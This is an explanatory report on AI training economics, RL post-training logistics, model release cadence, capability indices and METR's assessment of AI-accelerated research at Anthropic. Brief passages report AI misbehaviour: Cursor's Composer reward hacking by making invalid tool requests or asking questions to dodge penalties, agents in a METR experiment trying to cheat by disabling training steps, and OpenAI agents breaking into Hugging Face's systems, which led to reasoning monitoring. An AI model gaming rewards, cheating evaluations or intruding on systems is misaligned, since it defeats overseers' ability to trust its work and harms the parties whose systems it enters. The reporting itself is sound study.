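| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
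|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. "Final runs" here include both pretraining and post-training.

These shares are rough. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from company documents, but estimated the cost of most final runs from the amount of computation. They assumed that a GPU costs $1.50 to $3 an hour and does only a fraction of the work it could in theory. For RL, that fraction is 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. Halving the fraction doubles the estimated cost of an RL run, so the choice matters for models that rely heavily on RL. MiniMax's share also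 depends on one family of video models. Without that family, it would be about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6% to 24%.

The figures also measure spending, and experiments often leave chips idle between jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the money. All the figures predate 2026, when RL took up much more of the leading laboratories' computing, and the final runs' share may have changed since.

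The small share of spending that goes to final runs helps explain why older abilities become cheap so quickly, because a competitor that learns the recipe from a publication, or copies the finished model by distillation, can skip many of the experiments. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

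### Can one researcher still do it?

One researcher with one machine can now run every main stage of post-training on a small model. In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, an article published by the company Pluralis, Siri describes doing this in "a matter of weeks" with eight A100 GPUs. The introduction mentions a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but the set-up and results describe one with 1 billion.

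The work followed the open recipe for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. Siri first did mid-training, with four passes over 35 billion tokens, and then SFT. The third stage trained the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The last stage was RL on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

| After this stage | GSM8K (school mathematics) | GSM-Plus (harder variants) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
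|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 3% | 23% |
| Mid-training | 34% | 26% | 26% |
| SFT | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Preference training | 37% | 27% | 21% |
| RL, 400 steps | 72% | 60% | 27% |

RL nearly doubled the model's GSM8K score, and training rewards were still rising when RL ended. The model also became much better at following instructions. After preference training, it complied fully with 61% of test prompts when answering without extended reasoning, compared with 47% for Meta's own tuned version. But it learned almost no science. It scored 27% on GPQA, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

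If the work took four weeks, it used about 5,400 GPU-hours, or $10,800 at $2 an hour. Microsoft AI's largest job would use as many chip-hours in 67 minutes. Siri also used free resources, including Meta's base model, Hugging Face's training data and a public set of around 200,000 mathematics problems with verified answers. Because memory was limited, Siri had to drop examples longer than 8,192 tokens from preference training, and thinks this may have distorted the results.

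Lambert, however, argued in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs, much as pretraining had become by early 2023. He thinks this can be solved, but only with a lot of money and commitment.

His reasons have little to do with school mathematics. Long attempts take up more memory, and the judge models that score open-ended work use computing time. Monitoring also requires computation. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring its models' reasoning at about 20% of the computation being monitored. A developer training a model to do legal research would face most of these demands, while Siri's checking program only had to compare final answers.

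Both accounts can be right because they describe different kinds of training. Siri reproduced a published recipe on a small model, which is becoming easier as recipes, data and software improve. Lambert describes all the training behind the best models, and the amount keeps growing. A hospital that wants a small model to sort letters may find post-training more affordable every year, while a university group finds it harder to study how the leading laboratories train their models.

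### How long does one attempt take?

More money can't always make an RL run faster, because the model has to finish each attempt, or rollout, before that attempt can be scored. Lambert reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of a production run. A turn is one stretch of writing by the model, usually followed by a result from a tool. The last column shows how long 1,000 updates would take if each had to wait for a single rollout of median length.

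| Type of task | Median duration | Turns | 1,000 updates in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 | 1.4 days |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 | 4.9 days |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 | 8.3 days |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 | 24 days |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 | 35 days |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 | 40 days |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 | 65 days |

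Adding GPUs lets a developer run more attempts at once, but it does much less to speed up each attempt, because the model writes tokens one at a time and often has to wait for one command to finish before choosing the next. A competitive coding attempt takes 34 minutes in a single turn, so nearly all of that time must go on reasoning and writing rather than waiting for tools.

The chart has no category for law, medicine or finance. Answering a medical exam question probably takes about as long as answering a mathematics question. A legal task that involves searching through emails and files is likely to take longer, perhaps as long as web research.

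Even 65 days is an underestimate for strictly sequential training on software engineering. Each update has to wait for the slowest attempt in its batch, which takes longer than the median attempt. If the slowest attempt in each batch took three hours, 1,000 updates would take 125 days. Most of the chips would be idle while the last few attempts finished.

### Training without waiting for every attempt

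Asynchronous training avoids most of this waiting. One group of chips generates attempts continuously, while another updates the model whenever enough finished attempts are ready. The second group regularly sends new weights to the first. In Microsoft AI's largest job, 4,096 chips generated attempts and 768 updated the model.

Suppose each software engineering attempt takes 93 minutes. If the developer updates the model every 10 minutes, 1,000 updates take about seven days once the first attempts finish, instead of the 65 days they would take if each update waited for a new batch of attempts. With 512 attempts per update, the number R1-Zero used, the system needs about 4,760 attempts in progress at any time (512 × 93/10). The developer finishes sooner by paying for enough chips to run them all at once.

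The drawback is stale data. By the time a 93-minute attempt finishes, the model has been updated nine times, so the attempt reflects an older version and may contain mistakes the model no longer makes. With seven-minute mathematics attempts and the same 10 minutes between updates, the data would be at most about one update old.

Developers correct for this by comparing the probabilities that the old and current versions of the model give to a token. If the old version gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the current one gives it 0.15, the ratio is 0.5 and the token counts for half as much in the update. The correction becomes less reliable as the versions become more different, so training algorithms usually limit how much the ratio can affect an update.

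Small calculation errors can distort this correction too. The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights, because they do the arithmetic differently. A 0.1% error on every token, always in the same direction, would compound to a factor of 2.7 over 1,000 tokens. To keep such differences small, Microsoft AI uses the same 16-bit number format in both systems, although formats with fewer bits would save memory. It mostly uses asynchronous training for its large runs and keeps synchronous training for small experiments and debugging.

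Sending out new weights also takes time, and the chips that generate attempts may have to stop while they receive the weights. Microsoft AI shortens the pause by sending weights to groups of servers in parallel. With 36 servers, for example, it can make four transfers at once, each to nine servers.

The gain can still be large. The June 2025 version of inclusionAI's *AReaL*, an open training system from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Ant Group, trained 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems, with comparable or better results, according to its developers. The same speed-up would cut 65 days to about 23. This is only an illustration, because the speed-up depends on how much time the synchronous system was wasting, and the developers did not measure it on Microsoft's tasks.

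Small runs have less need for these corrections. Siri tried three RL methods, including one that controls for stale data, and found only small differences in how they learned. Siri attributes this to its largely synchronous pipeline, which meant the data was rarely stale.

Developers can also make training shorter and cheaper by removing repeated calculations. Snowflake's *Arctic RL* reports cutting a run from about five days to 36 hours on 32 H200 GPUs. The run trained a specialised model to turn questions into database queries. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost would fall from about $7,700 to $2,300. Snowflake measured the speedup on its own software, against one configuration of another system.

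At the largest scale, developers may use the time they save to do more training. Republic World's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI* reports that Rocket, Microsoft AI's RL system, can support runs lasting several weeks or months on thousands of GPUs. The company is using it to train a model whose base has three trillion parameters, three times as many as the base of MAI-Thinking-1. Even if each update takes less time than it would have with older software, a run with many more updates on a larger model can still take longer and cost more.

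## Are new models released more often?

New models come out much more often than in 2023, partly because more companies release them and partly because each company sells more versions. Anthropic's releases were still becoming more frequent in 2026, while OpenAI's pace hardly changed. At both companies, models with a new whole version number, such as GPT-6, arrive about a year apart.

### What do the published counts show?

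Most published counts come from investors, bloggers and journalists, and each defines a release differently. In *The Release Clock*, the blogger Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven laboratories between March 2023 and mid-July 2026, treating models launched together as one release. The average interval between releases fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026 at OpenAI, and from 116 to 55 to 29 at Anthropic.

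SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) covers five laboratories and leaves out minor updates. By its count, Anthropic released six major models in the year to June 2026 and OpenAI five. Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. DeepSeek kept a steady pace, and Google's rate was flat until a burst in spring 2026. SwiftAlerts counts no Meta releases in that year, but both it and Segreto overlook Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026. Minor updates are also hard to exclude consistently, since the count includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which look like minor updates from their version numbers.

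Sullivan (2026), writing in Fast Company in September, counted flagship releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic released one every 46 days in the first half of the year and one every 26 days after that. OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. The interval between completely new flagships changed little at either company.

LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* uses the loosest rule, counting every variant as a release. It lists 32 releases from OpenAI and 16 from Anthropic in 180 days. The table converts all four counts to average days between releases.

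| Count | What it includes | Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftAlerts | Flagships, without minor updates | Year to June 2026 | 73 | 61 |
| Segreto | Flagships, same-day launches counted once | January to mid-July 2026 | 35 | 29 |
| Sullivan | Flagships | First half of 2026 | 46 | 46 |
| Sullivan | Flagships | July to September 2026 | 51 | 26 |
| LM Market Cap | Every variant | 180 days to November 2026 | 6 | 11 |

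The interval between OpenAI's model releases ranges from six to 73 days, depending mainly on which releases are counted. That choice also affects whether OpenAI or Anthropic appears faster, because OpenAI releases more variants and Anthropic releases more flagship models.

Whether releases seem to be speeding up also depends on the starting date. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tunguz (2026) found about 20 releases a month from major laboratories in Artificial Analysis's catalogue, with no upward trend since November 2025. This is consistent with Segreto, because the rate could be flat over those nine months and still be well above that of early 2025.

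Launch rates measured over short periods are especially unreliable. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list six model launches in the first half of 2026, or one every 30 days, and five more from 1 July to 7 October, or one every 20 days. This apparent acceleration is partly due to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, three models from one family that Anthropic launched within 15 days. The notes show no further launches up to 12 November, and extending the second period to that date gives one launch every 27 days, barely faster than in the first half.

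### The effect of pooling companies

If five companies each release a model every 60 days, at evenly spaced times, a new one appears every 12 days. If only two of those companies had existed a year earlier, the interval would have been 30 days then, so it would have fallen by more than half although no company had sped up. A real change can also be hard to see in a pooled count. If one of the five companies doubles its pace, the interval falls only from 12 days to 10.

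The median of pooled data can also mislead when companies release models close together, as they sometimes do. If the five companies release on successive days and then wait, the gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 56 days. The average is still 12 days, but the median is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic both launched models on 22 September.

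Segreto's average interval between releases across all seven laboratories fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. Segreto attributes this largely to the growing number of laboratories, but the company figures suggest that faster releases by individual companies mattered about as much. Between 2024 and 2026, the pooled interval shrank by a factor of 3.6, OpenAI's by 2.9 and Anthropic's by 4. At their 2026 rates, the two companies made roughly half of the releases counted that year.

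If the trend continues, Segreto calculates, a new model will be released every day by about 2029. However, part of the past acceleration came from a change that companies can't repeat. As Segreto acknowledges, they stopped saving their improvements for an annual flagship and began selling smaller updates.

### What do the companies' own dates show?

The next table has two parts, both based on launch dates from the companies and from Epoch AI's list of models. The first part counts only new whole version numbers. The second counts every new version of each company's most capable public model, leaving out cheaper, smaller and "Pro" versions. It starts with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 because OpenAI's earlier names, such as GPT-4o and o1, don't form a single series. It divides the period at 5 February 2026, the day of the shared launch.

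| Rule | Company | Period | Releases after the first | Average interval in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1 | 877 |
| Whole numbers | OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 1 | 392 |
| Whole numbers | Anthropic | Claude 1 (March 2023) to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 2 | 176 |
| Whole numbers | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1 | 448 |
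| Whole numbers | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 1 | 383 |
| Every version | OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 3 | 61 |
| Every version | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 53 |
| Every version | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 | 86 |
| Every version | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 4 | 52 |

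Releases of new whole-number versions have not sped up at every company. OpenAI's interval more than halved, but Anthropic took longer to go from Claude 4 to Claude 5 than from Claude 1 to Claude 3. There are very few intervals to compare, and companies can number their models however they like.

Anthropic did release models more often if every version is counted. One recent gap between releases was only 12 days, because Anthropic introduced the more powerful Fable line soon after Opus 4.8. The website Globaia also lists a Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026. If Anthropic launched it after 12 November, when the release notes end, the recent average rises from 52 days to between 56 and 60, still well below 86 days.

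OpenAI's apparent speed-up depends too much on where its releases are divided to count as a trend. If the split is moved one model later, to GPT-5.4, the average gap between releases instead rises from 53 days before the split to 61 after. The count also gives every version equal weight, although GPT-5.1 scored no higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of model ability.

### What does a release contain?

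A release can be anything from a new base model to a cheaper version of last month's flagship. If Kourabi and Patel are right that o1, o3 and GPT-5 share GPT-4o's base, OpenAI made three major releases from that one base in the 451 days after it launched GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published which base each model was built on. AI Futures Project also had to guess what base a later model might use in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*. The possibilities included GPT-4.5 and a smaller model distilled from it.

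Epoch AI explains why reusing or shrinking a base model made sense at the time. It estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. Tripling the pretraining would have cost another $400 million, and tripling the post-training another $4 million. New methods for training reasoning models made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining, though its cost advantage shrinks as post-training grows.

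Many releases adapt one advance for different customers. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, faster and cheaper models that bring advances from GPT-6 Astra to everyday use. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 the same day, and says it matches Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. Google divided Gemini 4 into Hydrogen, Argon and Carbon, then added Neon in November. Willison (2026), a blogger who tests new models, found the prices confusing.

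Two names can refer to the same underlying model. Republic World's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Challenges GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 may pass requests in sensitive areas such as biology to the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has some of these protections removed, and Anthropic offers it only to trusted partners.

Companies also sometimes change a model without renaming it. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an August update that made the model more reliable with facts and its answers more focused. A count based on version numbers would miss this update.

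### Updates from live use

Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, far more often than any of these counts suggest. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a training cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current checkpoint.
2. It turns the users' reactions into rewards, for example by noting whether they keep the model's edits.
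3. It updates the model's weights.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests and releases it if nothing important has got worse.

If Cursor repeated this cycle every five hours, the shortest interval it reports, it would produce 144 checkpoints in 30 days. That is about seven times the number of releases Tunguz counted from all the major laboratories in a month.

The short cycle is meant to avoid the stale data that asynchronous RL has to correct for. Live use also provides real users, who are harder to simulate than a computer.

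The reported improvements are small. In a comparison on Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues, who work for Cursor, don't say how many checkpoints these improvements took.

Frequent updates also create frequent chances for reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures. In another case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

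The method suits coding because Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. Slow feedback and confidentiality would make it harder to use in law or medicine. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent in coding too, as its model takes on longer tasks.

None of these five-hour updates replaces the base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 by taking the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, training them further on code and then applying RL. A company can therefore release its own models often while relying on another company to train the base model, which is the slowest and most expensive stage.

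### How long does the best model stay ahead?

Counting only models that score higher than every earlier model excludes most repackaged releases. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines more than 50 benchmarks.

GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. It was the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* treats this as a sign of much fiercer competition, but also notes that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it appeared. Comparing later models with GPT-4 therefore exaggerates the change.

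Even without GPT-4, leads appear to have shortened. The three longest were held by o1 (98 days), o1-mini (96 days) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84 days), and all began in 2024. No completed lead that began later lasted more than 61 days. This is better evidence of acceleration than a count of product names, but it also pools companies, so new competitors can shorten leads without any one company working faster.

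Some lead changes are also tiny. GPT-5's 61-day lead ended when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 to GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each score covers about nine points. Epoch AI expects that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. Tunguz uses a stricter test, counting only rises of at least three points in Artificial Analysis's top score, and finds a median of about three and a half months between them, roughly twice Epoch AI's interval.

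### Why do companies release models so often?

Willison quotes an argument that companies recover a large part of a leading model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before competition reduces profits. Suppose a model earns an extra $100 million a month while it leads, and a competitor will overtake it four months from now no matter when the model launches. Delaying the launch by a month would lose $100 million of a possible $400 million. A company in that position has good reason to release an improvement once it is ready, even if waiting would allow a larger one.

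Cheaper versions reach customers who don't need the best model. Tunguz found that about 84% of tokens on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, went to models well below the best available. The six models that handled most of the traffic scored about 77% as high as the leading model, at 2.5% of Claude Fable 5's price. OpenRouter's data leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it probably understates demand for the best models. Even so, it shows why a company might follow an expensive flagship with several cheaper models.

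Investors provide another reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to go public within about a year of Sullivan's September article. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Sullivan that each company had to show that its spending kept producing improvements. Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner, another research firm, added that laboratories time releases to protect their market share, win business customers and shape investors' expectations.

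OpenAI also needs revenue to pay for computing. In April, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) cited a report that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster. Frequent releases may help, but Rolfes doubted they would bring lasting revenue and profits. They might instead shorten each model's commercial life while the costs of computing and safety stayed high.

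## Are models improving faster, and is AI the cause?

Since 2024, the best public models have improved about twice as fast as before on the ECI, Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Anthropic's models began improving faster later, at the end of 2025. An outside study of the company concludes that most of that acceleration now comes from using AI in research. But much of the study's evidence is secret, and the arrival of large-scale RL could explain at least part of the change.

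### How the index turns many tests into one score

No single benchmark can show a long trend, because early models fail nearly all of its questions and later ones pass nearly all of them. The ECI links benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a simple formula:

score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. σ is the logistic function used earlier for reward models. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The table shows what the formula gives for two invented benchmarks with difficulties of 140 and 160, both with a = 0.1.

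| Model's ability | Score on easier benchmark | Score on harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 160 | 88% | 50% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |

Each row is ten index points above the last, but the gain on the easier benchmark shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7. The size of an index point therefore depends on the formula. A model that improves "twice as fast" gains twice as many index points a year, but its usefulness may not grow twice as fast.

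Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and the laboratories' greater focus on RL. In another analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted those three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI can't give a precise growth rate.

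The public scores show no second doubling in the rate of improvement by mid-2026. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 the following June, a gain of 12.5 points in 306 days, or 14.9 a year. Given the uncertainty in Fable 5's score, the rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 19 points a year, which is consistent with a modest speed-up but not with another doubling.

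### Why recent time horizons are hard to read

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

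METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Horizons would grow 3.3-fold in a year at the first rate and 17-fold at the second.

Recent measurements are too imprecise to show which rate applies now. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit. GPT-5 came out 182 days earlier. If its horizon was 3 hours, the doubling time between the two models was 91 days at the central estimate, but it could have been from 41 to 247 days. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

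The 50% success rate also makes the results look more impressive than a stricter standard would. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that Mythos Preview has nearly exhausted METR's tasks only at that level, leaving plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He also thinks much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters. The source of the gain matters for predicting the next one, though it may not matter to a company deciding whether to use a model.

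### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. AECI includes some of the company's internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

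METR judges from all the evidence it saw that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, although they still disagree about parts of it.

Few outsiders have had as much access to a leading laboratory as METR. Its list of what it saw, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in the efficiency of pretraining and RL, computing used for training in many areas, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR does not accept payment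 from the companies it evaluates, though the companies give it access and free use of their models.

Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical report that accompanies the model, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that METR calls the recent unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

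The result also depends on where the faster trend is assumed to begin. The April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview compares several starting points. With a break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The larger increase depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score, which was 5.8 points above the old trend. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1 point above it.

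Those scores could mean that Anthropic made one large jump with the Mythos family and then kept improving at its old pace. But a jump alone looks too small to explain METR's result. At the old pace of 15 points a year, a 6-point jump would raise one year's gain to 21 points, while METR's trend is about 29 points a year. A jump combined with faster improvement fits better. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. There are too few models on the graph to tell which description is right.

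The table compares the published estimates.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compares | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview system card | April | AECI growth before and after a chosen model | 1.86 or 4.28 times |
| Opus 5.5 system card, as Zvi reports it | September | Speed-up, without further detail | at least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | By October | Growth before and after the speed-up | about 1.7 times |
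| METR, benchmark estimate | November | AECI growth before and after October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | November | Current progress and progress from March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times (1.3–3) |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic planned to report on its own speed of progress "in the coming weeks".

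### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but regards that figure as very uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before, removing AI's 80% share of the increase would leave it at 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore be making progress 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2). The same calculation gives 1.23 times if progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.14 times if it is three times as fast.

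This is broadly consistent with Anthropic's August Risk Report. As described by Benzinga (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but had probably not doubled its speed. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy for its latest models.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the highest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing or other resources. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently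 meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also examined an earlier warning level. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this level.

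METR argues that AI is the main cause, partly because it could rule out the most obvious alternative, that training computation had started growing faster. Computation was already growing, and METR is confident that its growth did not speed up. Interviews and surveys were also consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. METR heard that AI mainly helps researchers and does little research entirely by itself, although METR saw signs that this may soon change.

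The surveys are weak evidence about the size of the effect. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR gave these answers little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because an individual's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. For example, a researcher who writes code faster still has to wait for a training run to finish.

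METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, where it found that the staff survey revealed little about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Respondents to METR's own survey (METR, 2026) estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

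Code counts are a more objective measure, but they are hard to translate into research progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder. In March, 130 of its employees gave a median estimate of a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, and the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

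METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher achieves. The reasoning can be illustrated with a common formula from economics:

research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

The exponent s is the weight given to code relative to other work. If the two matter equally (s = 0.5) and other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. If s is one-third, output doubles. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half the code is padding, the useful amount has risen only fourfold, and output doubles when s is 0.5. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling assumptions and conclusion.

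Models working alone have achieved much less. In a METR experiment reported by The Decoder, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people have already optimised. Human work on this problem was worth an estimated $250,000. Individual models were useful only up to budgets in the low thousands of dollars, and they barely added to overall progress. They also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end. METR tested only older models, the latest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The result fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where people still direct the research.

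Outsiders can't check METR's estimate of AI's share because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable safety argument, but he accepts that the redactions also protect Anthropic commercially.

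METR lists other ways it could be wrong. AECI mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, so progress on less clearly defined work may have sped up less. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates appear to have increased again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

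### Did Anthropic simply adopt large-scale RL later?

The most interesting objection to METR's conclusion centres on the possibility of a slow starting point. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* examined each laboratory's progress separately, using ordinary ECI scores, and found that the doubling in 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. OpenAI's models began improving faster when it introduced reasoning models, and for a time they were the best available, so the trend for the best model was nearly the same as OpenAI's own. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024.

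Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible even without AECI or unreleased models. In the sparse data available, the change looks much like OpenAI's a year earlier, with a fairly straight trend line before it and another, about twice as steep, after it. nostalgebraist asks why both changes shouldn't have the same cause, large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

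If reasoning RL had doubled the pace of the whole field in 2024, and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, the yearly gain in the best score should have risen from 8 points to 16 and then 32. The public scores up to June 2026 show only the first doubling, but they exclude the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate, and a change at one company can take time to affect the overall record.

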